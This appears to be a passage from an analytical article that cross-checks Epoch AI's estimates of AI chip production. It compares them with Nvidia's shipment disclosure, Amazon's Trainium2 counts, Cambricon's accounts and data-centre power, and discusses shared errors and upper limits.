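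A consistent gap between two estimates can be more informative than agreement. Epoch estimates the number of 3-nanometre logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. In every quarter of 2025, its estimates were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's. Random errors would usually make some quarters too high and others too low, so the gap probably has a cause that lasted all year. Epoch suggests that the true price may sometimes have been above $20,000. An average price of about $21,600 would remove the gap for the year as a whole, if SemiAnalysis's counts are right.

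**How "Other" absorbs error.** Epoch subtracts the four designers' demand from total supply and calls the remainder "Other":

"Other" = estimated supply − estimated demand from the four designers

The remainder, "Other", can include chips from other designers, idle capacity, stock held by suppliers and error. Epoch says so and advises against treating it as spare capacity. But because "Other" can take almost any positive value, the totals always add up. If Epoch missed $1 billion of Nvidia's HBM, "Other" would be $1 billion too large, and the table would show no sign of the mistake.

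Estimating the contents of "Other" separately could expose an error. For CoWoS in 2025, "Other" comes to about 84,000 wafers. Morgan Stanley assigns roughly 46,000 wafers to customers that Epoch does not track, such as Marvell and AMD's Xilinx division. That leaves about 38,000 wafers of idle capacity or error, which is about a tenth of Nvidia's total.

Epoch's best evidence that the "Other" remainder measures something real comes from late 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM. "Other" reached about $2.65 billion in the fourth quarter, or 36 percent of the HBM market, then fell to $940 million, or 15 percent, the next quarter, after US controls took effect. Epoch estimates that Samsung's reported shipments to China in December alone were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would account for half or more of the fourth-quarter remainder.

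The fall in "Other" is more convincing than the rise. Epoch's four designers used 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, so "Other" was already about a third of the market before the December rush, and its share barely rose in the fourth quarter. It grew by about $1 billion mainly because Epoch's estimate of the whole market, which depends on Counterpoint's market shares, jumped by about half. Still, the model includes no Chinese buyers, and "Other" fell by more than half just as they lost access, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

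### The H20 write-down

Epoch also uses Nvidia's unsold H20s to check its production cost estimates. It converts the $1.9 billion write-down into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies that each cost about $2,700 to $3,200 to make. Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025), a Reuters story from July, cited unnamed sources who put Nvidia's H20 stock at 600,000 to 700,000.

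This test is better than most because it can detect a fairly large error in the HBM price. If memory is about half of the H20's cost, as it is for the B200, a one-third higher HBM price would bring the chip's cost to about $3,400. The same $1.9 billion would then cover only 560,000 chips, fewer than Reuters reported. The test could miss a smaller error, or a memory cost that is too low combined with a logic cost that is too high.

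The check also depends on what the $1.9 billion paid for. NVIDIA (2025) reported a total charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and for supplies it had committed to buy. Dividing the whole charge by about $2,900 would give more than 1.5 million chips, so Epoch is right to use only the inventory part. But some of that inventory could have been unfinished chips or loose memory. If a quarter of it was, the finished chips cost $1.4 billion, or only about $2,200 each if there were 650,000 of them.

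It is also unclear how Reuters' sources arrived at their count. The count is independent of Epoch's cost estimates if the sources knew Nvidia's inventory directly, but if they divided the published write-down by an estimated cost, they used the same calculation as Epoch. The inventory could also have changed between April, when Nvidia's quarter ended, and July. Even a perfect match would confirm only what an H20 costs to make, not how many chips Nvidia sold.

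### Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Nvidia disclosed how many Hoppers and Blackwells it had shipped outside China. This allowed a much more direct test, and Epoch AI compared the numbers with its revenue model's estimates.

| Through October 2025 | Nvidia | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
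| Total | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The Hopper result is not an independent test, because Epoch had used the same disclosure to adjust its Hopper prices, which affected the count. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At the $25,000 per chip implied by Nvidia's figures, that would mean 5 million Hoppers. Prices closer to $30,000 reduce the count to 4.3 million, but Epoch's Hopper revenue is still a quarter higher than Nvidia's $100 billion. Rounding could explain part of that gap, and so could server parts or cheaper L40 chips included in Epoch's total.

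The Blackwell result is a real test because Epoch based its Blackwell prices mainly on the cost of racks. The model's estimate fell 460,000 chips short of Nvidia's count. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, since Nvidia counted 6 million dies and Epoch's estimate is equivalent to only about 5 million.

If Epoch assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, moving back enough to remove the 300,000 extra Hoppers would add only about 220,000 Blackwells, roughly half of the shortfall. Epoch's single prices imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, so for price errors alone to explain the shortfall, 3 million chips would have to average about $33,000 each. That is the very bottom of Epoch's range for the B200 and well below its range for the B300. A combination of the two errors seems more likely than either alone, perhaps with more of the cheaper standalone chips than Epoch assumed.

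**Could the wafer comparison have found the shortfall?** At 15 packages per wafer and a 90 percent yield, the shortfall of 460,000 Blackwells equals about 34,000 wafers. If the 300,000 extra Hoppers in Epoch's model belong to the same year, they offset about 11,000 of those wafers, leaving a net error of 23,000. Correcting the error would raise Epoch's 2025 total from 377,000 wafers to 400,000 with the Hopper offset, or 411,000 without it.

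Outside estimates of Nvidia's 2025 wafers vary by more than that:

- DIGITIMES forecast 380,000 in October 2024, counting only the CoWoS-L version.
- Morgan Stanley estimates 390,000 at TSMC and 425,000 including other companies.
- Nenni's 63 percent, applied to Epoch's capacity estimate, gives 406,000.

The outside estimates span a range of 45,000 wafers, more than the whole Blackwell shortfall. All of them are higher than Epoch's 377,000, as they would be if Epoch had counted too few chips, but an analyst would have had little reason to blame the chip count. If 14 packages fit on a wafer instead of 16, the same 2.54 million Blackwells need 25,000 more wafers, enough to produce a gap of the same size. On this evidence, Epoch reasonably described its 377,000 as in line with outside estimates.

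The memory comparison would have made the uncorrected chip count look more accurate than the corrected one. The missing Blackwells, with an average of about 230 gigabytes each, would add $1.7 billion of HBM, or $1.1 billion after removing the extra Hoppers. Nvidia's share of the market would rise from 69 percent to between 72 and 74 percent, further from TrendForce's 68. Correcting the chip count would therefore bring Epoch closer to Nenni's packaging share but weaken its closest match on memory. The limit on total supply would not have revealed the error either, because adding the missing chips still leaves the four designers below 100 percent of both packaging and memory.

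### What the stated ranges leave out

Epoch AI calculates 90 percent intervals for its component estimates from 10,000 random draws. It said that in an earlier version of the study, each draw picked a value for every input independently. For example, a high packaging yield in one draw made a high HBM price neither more nor less likely.

Independent errors can partly cancel. For example, an estimate that multiplies four inputs, each known to within 10 percent, is known to within about 20 percent if the errors are independent. If all four inputs are wrong in the same direction, the estimate could be 34 percent too low or 46 percent too high.

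Epoch AI's estimates of component costs give a sense of how much this can matter. They put memory at 63 percent of what the four designers spent on components in the last quarter of 2025. Varying only the cost of memory gives a range of 60 to 67 percent. Setting memory at one extreme and every other component at the opposite extreme widens the range to 54 to 73 percent. The wider range is a worst case, and the right range is probably between the two.

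Some of the errors in the wafer estimates are probably correlated, because Epoch uses the same layout method to estimate packages per wafer for every chip. If real packages need more room than the method allows, Epoch has overestimated how many fit on a wafer for all four designers.

Total supply is less reassuring if the designers' estimates share errors, though demand is still unlikely to exceed it. Epoch estimates about a zero chance that its four designers' 2025 demand exceeds CoWoS supply. If each designer's wafer estimate instead has a typical error of 10 percent, and 600,000 to 690,000 wafers is a 90 percent range for supply, the chance is about 4 percent with independent errors and 9 percent with identical errors.

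Independent draws can also make an interval too wide. A higher HBM price raises the memory cost of each TPU but lowers Epoch's estimate of how many TPUs Google bought, so Google's estimated HBM spending changes little. If the component study draws a new HBM price without changing the TPU count, it overstates the uncertainty in Google's share.

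## What evidence could expose an error that all three routes share?

Nvidia's shipment disclosure exposed the shortfall in Epoch AI's Blackwell count because Nvidia knew how many chips it had shipped and did not need to estimate prices, wafers or memory. Other evidence also avoids some of these inputs, but each kind requires a new assumption.

| Evidence | Inputs it avoids | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
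| A company's unit count | Prices, yields, packages per wafer, memory | What the company counts, and on what date |
| Chips at known data centers | The same | Those sites' share of all chips |
| Data-center power | The same | Watts per chip, and which chips use the power |
| Teardown of a chip | Guessed sizes of dies and interposers | Other chips of that model are the same |
| Purchase contract | Production costs and margins | Other buyers pay a similar price |

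A teardown or a contract does not count chips. It only replaces an estimated input with a measured one.

The interposer is probably the most useful thing to measure in a teardown. As the Blackwell layout showed, an error of one millimetre can change the number of packages per wafer, and a laboratory can measure a package more precisely than that. A teardown of a Google TPU would be less useful. Epoch AI takes TPU die sizes from industry analysts, who could be wrong. But if the die in the earlier hypothetical TPU were larger, so that 54 fit on a wafer instead of 60 and the yield fell from 75 to 73 percent, the estimated price would rise by only about 2 percent. A teardown can't measure packaging yield, because examining a working chip doesn't reveal how many others failed.

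A contract gives a real price, but only for one buyer. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft pays about $10,000 for AMD's MI300X, the bottom of a range that reaches $15,000. If half of the chips sold for $15,000 and the rest for $10,000, dividing all the revenue by Microsoft's price would give a count 25 percent too high. Apple's reported price for GB300 racks would make the count too low. It works out to about $53,000 per chip, which is high partly because it includes networking equipment. Using it in the worked example for October 2025 would cut the B300 count from 615,000 to 498,000.

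### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon designs the Trainium2 for its own data centers, so the chip has no market price. Epoch AI has less confidence in its estimates for Amazon than in those for any other company it tracks. However, many Trainium2s are in two very large data centers, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Both belong to Project Rainier, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips were there, then scaled up:

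all Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

| Input, end of 2025 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Madison | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | | 60–90% |

The middle values give about 1.8 million chips. Epoch's simulation gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90 percent interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Epoch's first published estimate, made from the same evidence in early January 2026, was 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon (2026) reported that 1.4 million had "landed". The first estimate was almost 80 percent too high and the later simulation's median 36 percent too high, although the simulation's interval included the correct figure.

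The two shares are the weakest inputs. With 1,034,000 chips at the sites, the highest shares give a total of 1.35 million and the lowest give 2.46 million. A total of 1.4 million would require the two sites to hold 74 percent of all Trainium2s, close to the 76.5 percent maximum that Epoch's ranges allow.

Epoch may also have overestimated the number of chips at the sites. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier contained nearly 500,000 Trainium2s, and in February 2026 it still put the number at "500,000+". If New Carlisle had 500,000, and the other inputs kept their middle values, the model would give 1.41 million. But "500,000+" is a minimum, and it is unclear whether the figure covers both sites.

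Epoch's upper figure for New Carlisle, 1 million, comes from Amazon's plan for the end of 2025. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* instead says that Anthropic expected to use 1 million Trainium2s in total. Dividing that by 75 percent, the middle estimate of Anthropic's share, gives 1.33 million, which is much closer to Amazon's figure.

The packaging route was more accurate than the site count, even though the site count avoided wafers, yields and prices. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used wafer allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of 1.375 million. Some of the packaging route's accuracy must be luck, since the forecast was made near the start of the year and some of the chips would not have reached Amazon by the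 end of it. The site count was not completely independent, because Epoch based the sites' share of Anthropic's chips on another SemiAnalysis estimate.

Amazon's own figure is also ambiguous. According to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*, the company said on its earnings call that it had landed "over 1.4 million" chips. That count probably applies to February 5, not December 31, so at Epoch's estimated delivery rate for late 2025, it would include about 125,000 chips that arrived after year-end. But if "landed" means running, Amazon had received more chips than it reported. Epoch suggests an uncertainty of about 10 percent, far too little to explain the gap between 1.4 million and 1.9 million.

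The disclosure also leaves out Amazon's older AI chips, the Trainium1 and Inferentia. Epoch's estimates of how many Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. These chips are much less powerful than the Trainium2, so omitting them affects a count of chips more than a measure of computing power.

**An inaccurate count can still improve the estimate if its error is independent.** In the earlier example, the average of three routes with 15 points of shared error had a typical error of 17 percent. The interval for the Trainium2 site model corresponds to a typical error of about 22 percent. If that error were independent of the errors in the three routes, averaging the site count equally with the three-route average would reduce the typical error to 14 percent. If the site count's typical error were instead 35 percent, about the size of the actual miss, equal weighting would increase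 the error to 19 percent.

An independent site count of this quality is better at exposing large shared errors than modest ones. Even with no shared error, it would typically differ from the three-route average by about 23 points, so a shared error of 15 percent would be easy to miss. Mistaking dies for packages would be much easier to notice because it doubles the count.

### Counting chips by their power

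Dividing a data center's power by the power per chip gives another estimate of its chip count. Epoch AI says a facility typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because cooling, networking and the rest of the servers also use electricity. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at 200,000 Nvidia Hoppers and 300 megawatts, which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or about 670 chips per megawatt.

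A company's total power is harder to convert into a chip count. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes Amazon as saying it added more than 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months, mainly for Trainium and Nvidia chips. The table uses invented power ratings and Epoch's factor of two.

| Chip mix | Power per chip, with overhead | Chips from 3.8 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
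| All rated at 500 watts | 1 kilowatt | 3.8 million |
| Half at 500 watts, half at 1,000 | 1.5 kilowatts | 2.5 million |
| All rated at 1,000 watts | 2 kilowatts | 1.9 million |

Product mix therefore matters here too, and an analyst who misjudges it in the other three routes could repeat the mistake. Power figures can also be circular. Pilz and colleagues estimate many systems' power from the chips inside them, so dividing one of those estimates by watts per chip would only return the original chip count.

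A company's disclosure can narrow down the mix of chips. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) said it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. The total is reasonably close to the 2.5 million in the middle row, but the two figures cover different 12-month periods. Some of the new power may also have been unused until chips arrived, or may have supplied other computers.

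Unit counts can also test the assumption that chip purchases grow in line with capital spending. Amazon's October 2026 rate of one installation every 14 seconds equals about 2.25 million a year, 7 percent above 2.1 million. But D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The periods do not match exactly, and the spending also covers robots and satellites. Even so, an analyst who raised the chip count by 70 percent to match the growth in spending would probably have badly overestimated it.

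### Cambricon's units and revenue

Amazon disclosed units without the matching revenue, but Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes both. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives 117,436 chips and boards sold and 6.48 billion yuan of revenue from cloud products, which include its data-center AI chips. An analyst can therefore calculate the average price instead of assuming it.

The unit count includes small embedded chips that Cambricon sells for "edge" devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates that these brought in about 471 yuan each in 2024. At that price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 came from about 7,200 chips. That leaves 110,200 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, at an average price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500). The average does not depend much on the edge estimate, since it would be 55,200 yuan with no edge chips and 62,900 yuan with twice the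 estimated number.

Cambricon also reports the cost of its cloud products, which comes to 26,300 yuan per chip and implies a gross margin of 55 percent. The table shows how accurately an analyst without the unit count would have estimated the price using some common methods.

| Assumed price | Yuan | Chips | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average for 2024 | 46,560 | 139,000 | +26% |
| Middle of the reported market range | 70,000 | 92,500 | −16% |
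| Production cost plus a 60% margin | 65,800 | 98,500 | −11% |
| Production cost plus a 75% margin | 105,300 | 61,500 | −44% |

The first count is higher than the total number of units Cambricon disclosed selling, so it can't be right, whatever the number of edge chips. Epoch thinks the price rose because the largest customer in 2024 had negotiated a discount, and because US restrictions on Nvidia's H20 then increased demand for Chinese chips. The last two rows use the true production cost, which an outsider would normally have to estimate as well. Even with that cost known, assuming a margin typical of Nvidia would have cut the count almost in half.

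This test applies only to Cambricon's prices, so it cannot show whether Epoch's price for a B300 is right, but it gives a sense of how large the errors in such estimates can be. The accounts also allow a rough check on packaging costs. Packaging and testing each Siyuan 590 cost about 3,100 yuan ($450), close to the $400 assumed for packaging the hypothetical TPU.

Even an official unit count can mislead if the product mix is unclear. Cambricon lists 857,057 chips and boards in stock, about seven times its annual sales. If they were all Siyuan 590s, they would have cost about 22.5 billion yuan to make, but the company values its entire inventory at 4.9 billion, so most of them must be much cheaper products. Stock rose by only about 5,400 units, although Cambricon made 10,200 more than it sold. The rest of the surplus may have gone to internal use, samples or scrap.

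Epoch's figure for 2024, about 25,000 Siyuan 590s, has some outside support. One customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79 percent of Cambricon's revenue and reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, which is 80 percent of Epoch's figure. This match would be weak support if the 20,000 was calculated by multiplying a total of 25,000 by the customer's share of revenue.

### How many chips can outsiders locate?

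Finding every chip would make a production estimate unnecessary, but public information covers only a small fraction of chips. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for AI supercomputers that, when they opened, had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance. They then compared the number of chips in systems confirmed to be running as of March 2025 with public estimates of production.

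| Chip | Estimated production | Located | Share located |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 4% |
| All AI chips | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

The count of 1.2 million chips is a minimum for the total, so it could disprove only a production estimate below that figure, which is about a tenth of the likely number. It cannot reveal an overestimate, because the missing chips may be in places nobody has found. Companies have little reason to publicise their smaller clusters, and Chinese owners may want to avoid attention from US regulators.

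Scaling up the number of located chips does not give a reliable total either, because the share located varies so much by owner. Pilz and colleagues located 43 percent of the H100s that Meta reportedly had, but only 5 percent of Google's. Applying Meta's rate to all 830,000 located H100s and H200s would give a total of about 2 million, while applying Google's rate would give almost 18 million. Some of the production figures also depend on inputs from the revenue route. For example, the estimate for the H800 and A800, Nvidia's earlier models for China, divides $5 billion of reported spending by $25,000 per chip.

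Coverage is much better for a chip concentrated in a few places. Epoch's estimate for the two Rainier sites equals about 74 percent of Amazon's Trainium2 total. If the site estimate was right, it would have exposed any total that was more than about a quarter too low.

### Steps for an estimator

The first step is to record the original source of every input, its date and what it measured. For the Trainium2 model, this would show that SemiAnalysis supplied one of the shares and that Amazon's statements helped set the range for New Carlisle. An analyst could then avoid treating another SemiAnalysis figure as a fully independent check. But such a record cannot reveal an unpublished method, a supplier that two banks both interviewed, or a mistake that two analysts make separately.

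An analyst testing a shared input should change it in every route at once. In the earlier B200 example, all three routes gave 3.0 million chips. Lowering the packaging yield from 93 to 80 percent in the packaging formula alone reduces their average by 5 percent. Lowering it in the memory formula and the cost-based price as well reduces the average by 12 percent. A simulation should also use the same random yield for all three counts in each draw. This gives a more realistic range, but it does not show which yield is correct, and it leaves out any shared input the analyst has not identified.

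A revenue count that uses transaction prices instead of cost-based prices doesn't depend on yields, memory prices or assumed margins. The best transactions have a known total price and a known number of chips, as in AMD's sale for the El Capitan supercomputer. The analyst still has to allow for discounts and other equipment included in the price, and needs to know the product mix. A reported average price may have been calculated from someone else's chip count, as the H20's could have been.

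Finally, an analyst should report upper limits separately from central estimates. Epoch's central estimate for Nvidia's 2025 sales is 4.5 million chips, and its figures leave about 84,000 CoWoS wafers unused by the four main designers. If Nvidia had used all of them for Blackwells, at 15 packages per wafer and a 90 percent yield, it could have sold about 1.1 million more chips, for a limit of 5.6 million. The central estimate is more useful for judging Nvidia's growth, while an inspector checking declarations under an international agreement would need the limit. The limit depends on the supply estimate, and rises to about 6.2 million at the top of Epoch's range for TSMC's capacity.
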